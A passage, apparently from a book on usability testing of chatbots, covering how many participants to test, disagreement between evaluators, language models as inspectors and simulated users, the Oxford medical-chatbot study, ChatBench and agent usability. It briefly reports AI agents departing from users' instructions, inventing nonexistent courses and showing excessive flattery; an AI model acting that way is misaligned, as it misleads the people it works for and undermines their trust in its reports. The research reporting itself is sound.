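Effortmark's *Teaching beginners to find usability problems* argues that beginners should learn an explicit way of categorising problems before they start looking for them. It reproduces a grid by the researchers Skov and Stage for recording whether a problem slowed the user down, whether they understood what was happening, whether they were frustrated and whether they needed help from the person running the test. The mother's misreading of "applying" would show up only under understanding, because she was quick and content and asked for no help. For a chatbot that gives advice, the grid therefore needs another column for what will happen if the user acts on what they now believe. In the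 mother's case, the entry would be that she loses the autumn's free hours, which makes the problem at least a 3.

Severity should stay separate from frequency. If one parent in nine makes this mistake, it's uncommon in the test but still serious.

### How many people to test

Many teams test with five people because they expect five to find about 85% of the problems. The idea goes back to the early 1990s. Fox (2015) describes two studies by Robert Virzi, in which 20 students tested an electronic calendar and 12 people tested a voicemail system. Virzi drew random samples of different sizes from these participants and found that four or five people revealed about 80% of the problems the whole group had found.

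Nielsen and Landauer turned the pattern into a formula. Suppose that each participant has a chance *p* of exposing a particular problem. The chance that one person misses it is 1 − *p*. If participants are independent, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one person exposes it is

share of problems found = 1 − (1 − p)^n

They fitted this curve to data from five user tests and six expert inspections and found values of *p* from 0.12 to 0.58, with a mean of 0.31.

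| Chance that one person exposes a problem (p) | Found by 5 people | Found by 10 people | People needed to find 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 84% | 98% | 7 |
| 0.12 | 47% | 72% | 19 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 40% | 45 |

The familiar figure for five people depends on the mean of 0.31, which combines user tests with expert inspections. The highest value, 0.58, came from experts in both usability and the kind of telephone banking system they were inspecting. The lowest came from a user test of an office system that included a spreadsheet and a word processor. Fifteen people found 145 problems, and 76 of those affected only one person each, which suggests that many more remained.

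In Nielsen and Landauer's medium-sized example, value for money peaked at four evaluations, but further ones were still worth their cost up to the sixteenth, and they didn't conclude that everyone should stop at five.

MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* makes the narrower claim that five people find about 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users on the tasks tested. The total number of problems is unknown.

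### Why the formula is optimistic for chatbots

Some problems are easier to find than others, and using an average for *p* hides this. A chatbot might have 20 problems, ten that each have a 57% chance of troubling any given participant and ten that each have a 5% chance. Five people would find nearly all of the common problems but only about two of the rare ones, or 61% of the total. The formula, using the mean of 0.31, predicts 84%. Ten people would find 70%, but the formula predicts 98%.

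A team can estimate *p* from its own sessions, but the same difficulty affects the estimate. Nielsen and Landauer's method uses the average number of problems that one participant exposes and the average number of different problems that a pair exposes:

p = 2 − (problems found by a pair / problems found by one person)

total number of problems = problems found by one person / p

In the imaginary chatbot, one person exposes 6.2 problems on average and a pair exposes 9.1. These averages give an estimated *p* of 0.53 and an estimated total of about 12 problems, when there are really 20. The common problems keep turning up, which makes the list look nearly complete. A team can check for this by counting the problems that only one person ran into. If they make up half the list, as they did for the office system, the team has probably missed a lot.

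The chatbot's varying answers lower *p* further. Suppose a council web page wrongly states that parents on Universal Credit can get Tax-Free Childcare. If half of the participants read it, *p* is 0.5, and five people have a 97% chance of exposing the error. If half of the participants instead ask the chatbot about this, and it gets the answer wrong one time in five, *p* is 0.1 and the chance is only 41%. If the observer recognises the wrong answer only half the time, *p* falls to 0.05 and the chance to 23%. A written answer key helps the observer recognise wrong answers, but finding failures much rarer than this requires other methods.

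Holmes and colleagues concluded that they needed 26 people to find WeightMentor's problems, far more than is usually recommended for websites. That estimate is hard to apply to other chatbots. They measured it against the 53 problems that their 30 participants found, so a study with 60 might have produced a higher estimate. WeightMentor also predates chatbots that run on large language models, whose answers vary more.

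Counting problems also treats them all as equally important, as Borsci points out. Under the usual assumptions, five people find the first 80% of problems and it takes another ten to find nearly all the rest. Those ten may still be worth testing, because one of the remaining problems could be the one that makes parents lose their free hours. According to Nielsen and Landauer, Virzi found that severe problems were much more likely than mild ones to turn up in user tests. That is less reassuring for a chatbot, since some of its worst failures cause no visible trouble during the session.

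Testing the chatbot with fifteen parents would be more useful to the council in three rounds of five than in one round. The council could fix the obvious faults after each round, so later participants wouldn't spend their sessions running into them. The tests would produce a list of problems to fix, but not a reliable failure rate.

### Different observers find different problems

The problems a usability test identifies also depend on who analyses the sessions. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators separately analysed videos of the same four sessions. Together they found 93 problems, of which only 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% by just one.

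Evaluators agreed more about severe problems. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), a companion paper by the same researchers, reports that 41% of the severe problems were found by all four evaluators and 22% by only one. But when each evaluator picked the ten most severe problems, no problem appeared on all four lists.

Experienced evaluators show the same effect. *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014) repeated the exercise with 19 usability professionals, nine of whom watched moderated sessions and ten unmoderated ones. On average, each reported about a third of the problems that their group found. They also disagreed about severity. Among problems that more than one person reported, one professional rated the problem critical and another rated it minor in 24% of cases for the moderated sessions and 30% for the unmoderated ones.

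These percentages partly depend on the number of evaluators, since a larger group produces a longer combined list. Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, therefore compares evaluators two at a time:

agreement = problems that both found / problems that either found

If one observer lists 12 problems and another lists 10, with 6 on both lists, they have found 16 different problems, and their agreement is 6/16, or 38%. Across 33 results from earlier research, Sauro found a median agreement of 27%, but the median was 59% when the evaluators had watched the same participants. Much of the disagreement between usability studies therefore probably comes from differences in participants, tasks and methods, though observers of the same sessions still miss or reject many of each other's findings.

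Some of the disagreement between observers may come from deciding which findings match. One observer may write "didn't understand 'applying'" and another "thought the nursery would send a code", and somebody has to decide whether this is one problem or two. Only one of the studies Sauro reviewed explained its method for making such decisions.

According to *The evaluator effect* (2003), a review of eleven studies, the simplest remedy is to use more than one evaluator. The council could have two people list problems separately before they compare notes, so that neither influences the other. An answer key also removes one source of disagreement, because observers can all see that "wait for my code" is the wrong plan, even though they may differ over why the mother was confused.

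### Can a model inspect the system instead?

A heuristic evaluation needs only an inspector and a list of design principles, so a language model is an obvious candidate for the job. For *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, researchers at the University of Washington gave GPT-4 screenshots of two phone apps, one for finding a flat and one for learning a language. They asked it to find violations of Nielsen's ten principles, such as preventing errors and keeping users informed about what is happening. Five freelance experts inspected each app in the same way.

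| | GPT-4 | Five experts together |
|---|---|---|
| Known problems found, rental app | 73% (97 of 133) | 57% (76 of 133) |
| Known problems found, language app | 77% (87 of 113) | 63% (71 of 113) |
| Reported items that were not problems, both apps | 95 | 9 |
| Problems involving several screens, both apps | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |

GPT-4's coverage is impressive compared with that of a single expert, who found only 17% or 18% of the known problems on average. The researchers compiled the list of known problems from what GPT-4, the experts and five research assistants had found, so any genuine problem that only GPT-4 found was added to the list and counted towards its score. The same was true of the experts. The percentages can therefore be used to compare GPT-4 with the experts, but they don't measure what share of all the problems either found.

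About a third of the problems GPT-4 reported were not real. For example, it reported that the phone's Wi-Fi icon was not standard, although the icon isn't part of the app. The instructions probably encouraged this, since they required at least two problems under each principle. Of the 14 most severe problems, the experts found ten and GPT-4 found nine.

A second comparison was much less favourable to the model. In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?*, Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on a Brazilian website of mining maps and data, where three experts had already found 66 problems. GPT-4o inspected 20 screenshots and found 14 of the 66, or 21%. It also found 27 genuine problems that the experts had missed, and reported another 27 that the researchers rejected.

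Differences in scoring partly explain the gap between 21% and the 73% and 77% in the other study. If Guerino and colleagues had also combined the two lists, they would have had 93 known problems. GPT-4o would have found 41 of them, or 44%, and the experts 71%. By Sauro's measure, GPT-4o and the experts agreed on 14 of the 93, or 15%. That is low, but some pairs of human evaluators have agreed less.

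Even some of the 14 matches are loose. The researchers matched GPT-4o's report of difficulty in getting help to the experts' complaint that nothing explained what a percentage meant, and its report of a "dense side menu" to the experts' remark that the filters by region made no sense. Fixing the problems in GPT-4o's reports could easily leave the experts' problems in place.

Several of GPT-4o's false alarms were wrong predictions of what would happen after a click. It flagged feedback or confirmation requests as missing when the working site had both. *Investigating Multimodal Large Language Models to Support Usability Evaluation* (Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with two experts on a learning website and found the opposite error. The models often missed problems that depended on timing or on how the site responded, which static screenshots don't show.

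These models are all old now, and newer ones can operate a website instead of only looking at pictures of it, so these particular weaknesses may shrink. A chatbot has few screens to inspect, and GPT-4's greatest advantage over the experts was in spotting clutter and uneven spacing, which matter much less in a conversation. Langevin and colleagues found that evaluators identified more problems in a chatbot and a voice assistant when they used principles written for conversation than when they used Nielsen's. A team that wants a model to inspect its chatbot should probably give the model those conversational principles and a set of transcripts.

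None of these comparisons shows that a model can replace a usability test, because that would require comparing the model's findings with the problems participants had. The comparisons instead used experts' predictions of what would trouble people, and nobody checked whether those predictions were right. A model could reproduce an expert's list perfectly and still miss the nursery form, since the expert would probably have missed it too.

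### Can a model take the participant's place?

Sun and colleagues made this comparison with the Rufus shoppers. Their 40 participants first answered a long survey about their background, personality, daily routine and shopping habits. Each then did two shopping tasks, such as finding a monitor and an outfit for a summer wedding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played a "digital twin" of each person, using a description based on the survey, and did the same tasks on the real Amazon website.

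| Average per session | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to Rufus | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Total length of messages, in characters | 120 | 218 |
| Recommended products clicked | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Suggested questions clicked | 0.13 | 0.78 |

The conversations had about the same number of turns, but the twins wrote more and explored more options. They chose the same product as their human counterparts in only 1.3% of cases. However, Amazon sells so many monitors that even the same person might not choose the same one twice. The study didn't test how often people would, so it's hard to know how much of the mismatch is due to the twins.

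Some of the evidence in the twins' favour is weak too. Sun and colleagues report that the twins scored 0.9 out of 1 for matching people's decisions about whether to buy. But all the participants put something in their baskets, so a program that always bought something would have scored 1.

The twins' opinions of Rufus are more relevant to a usability test. On most survey questions, including those about trust and helpfulness, their ratings didn't differ significantly from people's, but a study of 40 people could miss real differences. The twins were less satisfied than people with the products they chose, and the paper contradicts itself about which group preferred Rufus to ordinary search.

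The written comments differed more clearly. People and twins both praised Rufus for being quick and well organised. But one participant was frustrated that Rufus got their gender wrong and first showed them men's clothes, and others complained that they saw fewer options than in an ordinary search. The twins rarely reported frustration and didn't mention the loss of options. A company that tested only with twins would have learned about Rufus's strengths but heard few of the most important complaints.

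Simulated participants are still useful for rehearsing a test. The council could have a simulated parent try the tasks to check whether the instructions make sense, the chatbot can complete the tasks and the recording works. If the simulated parent gets stuck because a page is missing, the council can load the page before testing with nine real parents.

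## When the model knows the answer but the person does not get it

A test with a simulated parent can show that the chatbot is able to give the right answer, but a real parent also has to get that answer out of it and understand it. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, and his colleagues measured how often people manage this when they ask about symptoms. Their study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), is probably the best evidence that a model can do well in automated tests and still fail its users.

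### The Oxford experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and hay fever. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario also described the patient's daily life and medical history, including irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

For each scenario, the 1,298 participants, all adults living in the UK, chose the service the patient needed: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. The three doctors had agreed on the right choice. Participants also named the medical conditions that had led them to their choice. This second answer counted as correct if it included any condition from a list that four other doctors had drawn up.

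Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers, and each person answered at most two scenarios. The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to each model 60 times.

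| Share that included a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot's replies in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group did better than all three chatbot groups. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so its success rate was at most about 48%.

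Choosing the right service was harder for everyone. The models working alone were right 56.3% of the time on average, and participants who used them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Even so, GPT-4o's users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical purposes.

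### Two points of loss

A correct answer can be lost when the person describes the problem, because the chatbot may not get the facts it needs. In the Oxford study, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. The answer can also be lost when the person reads the reply. In the same study, people's final answers contained a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations did.

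Multiplying the two shares gives the result for the person:

share of people with the right answer = share of conversations that contain it × share of those people who take it away

Roughly 69% of the Oxford participants received a right answer from their chatbot, and about half of those kept it, so about 34.5% of all participants ended up with a right answer. The share who kept it may be lower than half, because some participants may have named a correct condition that their chatbot never mentioned.

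The first loss may be a little smaller than it looks. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one match, so longer lists had an advantage, and a model asked directly for conditions may list more of them than it would in a chat. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation.

Of the two mothers who used the council's chatbot, one asked an incomplete question about "the tax free hours", and the other misread the word "applying" in the reply. A benchmark misses both problems because it supplies a complete question and nobody has to act on the reply.

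### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, on their own or because the chatbot asked, and the other nine never did.

One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The newspaper attributes about half of the failures to "user error", which seems harsh because people don't know which details point to gallstones. That is why doctors ask. Bean told the newspaper that the burden should not necessarily fall on users.

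Other participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invite a reply about stress. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two each focused on a single term in the message ("pre-eclampsia" and "Saudi Arabia") that had little to do with the problem. Another recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

In one example, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Emergency care was the right advice, because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in response to very similar messages, but only the second person said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is one of the main warning signs of this kind of bleed.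 The model may have been right to treat that as important. But it should have asked the first person how the headache started before advising them to lie down, because a stiff neck and sensitivity to light were already reasons for concern.

One pair of conversations can't show whether the missing word or chance caused the difference. Sending each message to the model many times would show which it was.

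The chatbots also mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and only 34.0% of the conditions they mentioned were on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of those were on the list, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Some participants still reached the right conclusion after a conversation went wrong. One with the kidney-stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misunderstood the symptoms and corrected it. Thirty transcripts are enough to find some causes of failure but too few to estimate how common each one is.

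### What exam questions and simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues also tested whether evaluations without real users would have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. They compared each model's exam score on a topic with its users' accuracy on the matching scenario. Three models and ten scenarios gave 30 comparisons. The exam score was higher than users' accuracy at naming conditions in all 30, and higher than their accuracy at choosing a service in 26.

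The higher exam scores aren't surprising, because an exam question supplies the relevant facts and a list of answers. But the scores were also largely uncorrelated with people's results, so they were little help in predicting which topics people would do best on. In several cases, a score above 80% went with a success rate below 20% among users.

Part of that mismatch is probably noise. There were only six exam questions about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain. With six questions, one more right answer raises the score by 17 percentage points. A larger set of questions might have shown a somewhat stronger relationship, but it would still have tested only medical knowledge, which the models had plenty of.

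In the other comparison, GPT-4o played the patient. Its instructions included "You do not have any medical knowledge", and it had to consult one of the three chatbots before answering the same two questions. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and chose the right service 57.3% of the time.

The simulated patients also varied much less than people. Bean and colleagues ran each combination of model and scenario ten times. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients chose the right service either every time or never, so a team would learn little more from ten such conversations than from the first.

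Scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were at most slightly easier for people. For choosing a service, people scored about 2 to 3 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

The simulator was basic, so this is evidence only against a common way of simulating patients. As in the customer-service studies, a more carefully built simulator might do better, and training it on real conversations may be the best way to build one.

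### ChatBench: exam questions turned into conversations

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, built such a simulator after running a large experiment with people. They took 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, covering mathematics at three levels, physics and moral reasoning. One question says that a number rounded to the nearest hundred is 500 and asks which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 it could not have been. (It could not have been 559, which rounds to 600.)

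Each participant in the main study answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot built on either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Participants could ask the chatbot anything but had to send at least one message per question. About half tried each of the nine questions alone before opening the chat, and the others went straight to the chatbot. Participants earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer.

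On the maths questions, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. People with Llama-3.1-8b did no worse than the model alone, partly because they caught some of its mistakes. The gap between the two chatbots therefore shrank when people used them. GPT-4o alone beat Llama-3.1-8b alone by an average of 25 percentage points, but its users beat Llama's users by only 9 points, or by 5 if they had tried the question first. A company choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one might decide differently based on the smaller gap.

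The usual way of scoring benchmarks exaggerates the difference between a model's results and its users'. Many leaderboards make the model answer with a single letter, and those scores differed from users' results by 21 points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the model answer in its own words, as a chatbot would, the average difference fell to 10 points. A team can make this change to its own benchmark at almost no cost.

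The more realistic score still predicted users' accuracy on individual questions poorly, with a correlation of about 0.45 between the model's accuracy and theirs. If users had just passed on the model's answers, the correlation would have been around 0.9. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the person copies the question almost exactly, the model answers and the person submits that answer.

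Chang and colleagues then looked at questions that the model always answered correctly on its own but that a person using it got wrong.

| What the chatbot had told the person | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

In most of these conversations, the chatbot never gave the right answer, often because the person had asked a related but different question or left out a number that the problem needed. In the Oxford study, it was more common for the chatbot to give the right answer and the person to miss it. This is probably because a maths question has one answer, which is easy to recognise among four options, while the medical chatbots offered several conditions and left the choice to the user. The percentages in the table are approximate because they are based on labels from a language model,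 but the difference between the two studies is large.

Using a chatbot still helped more than it hurt. Among people who first tried a question alone, 54% of wrong answers became right after the chat and 10% of right answers became wrong. At those rates, someone who would get 50 out of 100 questions right alone would finish with 72. Some of that gain might have come from taking a second look at the question.

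Conversation sometimes helped the model too. When people using a model correctly answered questions that it almost never got right alone, the chatbot had given the right answer in nearly half of the conversations. A benchmark would have underestimated what the person and the model could do together.

### Training a simulator on real conversations

Chang and colleagues built their simulator by training GPT-4o on participants' conversations on 60% of the questions, so that it learned what people typed and which answer they finally chose. They tested it on the remaining 40%. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimate for a question and real users' accuracy on that question.

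| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Give the question straight to the chatbot, with no simulated user | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Training clearly improved the simulator. Before training, the simulated user rarely made human mistakes, so it greatly overestimated how well people would do. Giving the chatbot the question directly, with no simulator, worked better than the untrained simulator and, for Llama-3.1-8b, only slightly worse than the trained one. A team that builds a simulator should compare it with this simpler test, which may be nearly as good.

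The simulator was trained on thousands of conversations with people, all about multiple-choice questions. A council with twenty transcripts from a pilot couldn't train one this way, and nobody knows whether a simulator trained on maths questions would behave like a parent asking about nursery.

Better prompts seem to be a weak substitute for such data, as they were with the simulated customers. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) reports the same difficulty in an experiment where people or models described a page layout for another model to recreate. Most models again described the whole layout in their first message, while people described it bit by bit. Teams that included a person produced less accurate layouts, mainly because the proportions were wrong.

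### How far the Oxford result carries

The Oxford participants were acting, like the people who played the τ-bench customers, and were paid a flat £2.25 however well they did, so they may have been less persistent than someone in real pain. But they also had a written sheet with every relevant symptom on it, which they could have copied into the chat. A real patient has to notice the symptoms and find words for them. It's hard to say which effect is larger, so the 34.5% isn't a reliable estimate of how real patients fare.

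The control group could search the web, so the study compares chatbots with what people already do, not with having no help. This explains most of the apparent conflict with ChatBench, in which people without a chatbot had nothing else to consult. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a review of 106 experiments that found the same pattern as ChatBench's maths results: on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

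Experts have this problem too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also describes a trial in which doctors who used GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it had 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors know which symptoms to mention, so they presumably had trouble deciding when to accept the model's answers.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a person who weighed the AI's evidence and their own perfectly would never do worse than either alone. Real people don't weigh evidence perfectly, and the paper's model predicts that a capable AI with different information from its user will do better alone than the pair, because the user loses some of the AI's advantage. The paper puts GPT-4o in that category and Llama-3.1-8b on the border of the category where the pair does best. If this is right, better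 models could widen the gap between how well the model does alone and how well people do with it, even while users' results improve.

A rerun of the Oxford study would also need a different control group. Search engines showed few AI summaries in the autumn of 2024, when Bean and colleagues collected their data. People who search for symptoms now often read an AI answer first, so the study would partly compare two kinds of chatbot.

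The most common objection is that the three models are old. But they already named conditions correctly 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario, so a model with perfect medical knowledge could add only about five points. Any large improvement would have to come from asking better questions or explaining the answer more clearly, which newer models may well do.

The models had more room to improve at choosing a service, but newer models aren't reliably better at it. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a test, without users, of ChatGPT models up to GPT-5. Most of them recommended a medical evaluation for every case, including the 13 in which self-care was enough. The Oxford participants instead underestimated urgency. A developer who saw only the models' results might make the chatbot less cautious, which could harm users if they already tend to play down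 their symptoms.

In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who co-wrote the Oxford study answers the objection by saying that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. The article doesn't name those studies, so it is better to look at the recent evidence directly.

### Chatbots that ask before they answer

The largest recent study suggests that a chatbot can reduce the first loss by interviewing the user. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) invited Fitbit users in the United States to discuss symptoms they really had, and 13,917 people completed a conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.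 Two of them asked about the standard topics that doctors cover, such as when the symptom started and what makes it worse, and two chose their own questions.

1,228 participants chose to report what a doctor or other professional had diagnosed. Breda and colleagues counted the chatbot as right if that diagnosis was among its top five. The interviewing versions were 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. Those that covered the standard topics were right 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Every version used the same model, so the improvement over the user-led version came from the instruction to ask questions.

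This is strong evidence about the first loss, because real users with real symptoms were randomly assigned to chatbots. However, some participants had seen a doctor before the chat and may have known which symptoms to mention, and the diagnoses were self-reported. The biggest limitation for comparison with Oxford is that the study scored the chatbot's list, not what the person concluded from it. A user who read five possible diagnoses and remembered the wrong one would still count as a success.

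People seem to accept the extra questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 163 people who had health questions of their own. Participants rated a chatbot that asked for context as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one, and they valued the questions even when these delayed the answer by several turns. However, these ratings don't measure whether people made better decisions, and users in the Oxford study thought well of GPT-4o even though it hadn't improved theirs.

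Simply telling a model to ask follow-up questions can make it less accurate, as happened in MediQ, an earlier benchmark cited in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026). Asking helps only if the questions are good, and current models still differ greatly in how well they ask them. In *Hx2Dx* (2026), models interviewed simulated patients, ordered tests and made a diagnosis. Some were right in only one case out of five because they hadn't collected the evidence they needed. When the researchers gave these models the transcript of a better interviewer, with its diagnosis removed, they came within a few percentage points of the strongest models.

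Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested how models respond to a vague first message. In July 2026, they sent messages from four scripted patients to three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nine of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. One patient wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and revealed only later that they had diabetes and had skipped insulin, which can be life-threatening. None of the models asked this patient about long-term illness or medication.

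A short instruction to ask first and advise later reduced the nine to zero. But with that instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply, so the instruction was more reliable at delaying advice than at drawing out the decisive fact. The test was small, with invented patients and one run per case, but it shows that models from the summer of 2026 still answered by default before they had the facts, much as the Oxford chatbots did.

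A reply that contains the right questions can still fail if they come last. In an example from Hua and colleagues, ChatGPT answered the vomiting message with possible causes, advice on food and drink and a list of warning signs, then finished with four questions. A patient who feels ill might read only the first few lines, decide it's food poisoning and close the app.

Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes a study in which a chatbot interviewed 98 real patients at a Boston clinic up to five days before their appointments. Its suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. Physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study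 had no comparison group, and it couldn't measure what patients would have done with the chatbot's answer alone because a doctor saw all of them afterwards.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

These studies make it likely that a well-designed chatbot now misses fewer right answers while the user is describing the problem. None of them measured whether more people leave with the right answer, and the Oxford figures suggest that better questions alone would not be enough. If the chatbots had named a relevant condition in 95% of conversations and people had still kept only half of those answers, about 47% of people would have ended up with a relevant condition, about the same share as those who searched the web.

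The closest thing to a repeat of the Oxford experiment is a Chinese trial that compared AI help with ordinary internet search. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025, but the trial's results don't appear to be out yet.

A team can find out why its own chatbot's users don't get the right answer without waiting for that trial. For each usability session, it can note whether the participant's messages contained the necessary facts, whether the chatbot's replies contained the right answer, and whether the participant's plan was right. If the replies rarely contain the right answer, the chatbot probably needs to ask more questions. If they contain it but participants still choose the wrong plan, the chatbot might put one clear recommendation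 first and drop the unlikely alternatives.

Each loss can also be tested more cheaply. Bean and colleagues published their participants' conversations, so a developer can send the incomplete first messages to a new model and see whether it asks for what is missing. Later messages can't be reused this way because the participants were replying to a different chatbot. To test the reading stage, the council could show parents a finished conversation in which every reply is correct and ask each one what they would do next.

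## Wrong expectations, misplaced trust and abandoned tasks

Showing parents a finished conversation tests whether they understand it, but not whether they would have asked the chatbot for the right thing, checked its answer or stayed long enough to get one. Those actions depend on what people believe about the chatbot and how much effort it takes to use. Software can find frozen sessions and repeated requests in a log, but a person is usually needed to find out what users believed.

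Wrong beliefs can do more damage when the chatbot acts for the user. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use Operator and Manus, two agents (chatbots that carry out tasks by operating a web browser and other software). Most participants often used ordinary chatbots, but none had used an agent before. In one-hour video calls, each person thought aloud while attempting two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

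Most people managed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be easy, but five problems kept getting in the way.

| Problem | Example from the sessions |
|---|---|
| People misunderstood what the agent could do and what it needed from them | Operator asked a participant to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides. The participant thought they had to make the slides themselves: "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me" |
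| The agent required trust before it had earned any | An agent planned a hotel stay without asking whether the participant wanted one bed or two |
| The agent didn't fit the way people wanted to work | Removing a block of text from one slide seemed to take longer than making the other seven slides |
| Communicating with the agent took too much effort | A participant who wanted only the finished result got "almost an overwhelming amount of information" |
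| The agent couldn't judge its own progress or limits | Manus recommended courses that didn't exist |

The questionnaires showed little of this. On the System Usability Scale, every combination of agent and task scored above average, and Manus got 90.6 for making slides.

OpenAI has since folded Operator into ChatGPT Agent, so some of these faults may be gone. Evidence about newer agents comes mainly from user reports. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to identify 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way the user hadn't expected. Departures from instructions or a plan made up a falling share of reported failures, down from 31% to 21% over those 18 months, while the share involving wasted resources, endless running or stopping too early rose. People post about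 what annoys them, and many of these posts were about programming, so the figures are better evidence of what kinds of failure exist than of how common they are.

### Not knowing what the chatbot can do

Some of Shome's participants thought they had to give the agent one step at a time, so they sent only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task. In a log, this would look like a success because the result matched the request. Another participant thought they would have to supply the source material for the slides and was pleasantly surprised when the agent did the research. Logs also don't show when someone never asks for help because they assume the chatbot can't give it.

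A parent could also expect too much of the council's chatbot. She might type "apply for the 30 hours for me", get a reply that begins "To apply for 30 hours", and think the chatbot has started her application. Software can count requests like hers that the chatbot can't carry out. A moderator can find out what she believes by asking her before the first task what she expects the chatbot to do, and afterwards what she thinks it has done.

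Automated logs can detect technical failures such as freezes, but they can't show how users interpret them. Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and many people didn't notice that anything had failed. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves.

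Asking users to remember past problems isn't a good substitute for watching them. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent failed to meet their expectations, and only 36 gave a specific example of the kind of failure the study covered. Each person then read short scenarios showing five of the 23 kinds of failure. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology, 13 said they had experienced it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it earlier. Across all 23 kinds, how often people recalled a failure had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how often they recognised it in a scenario.

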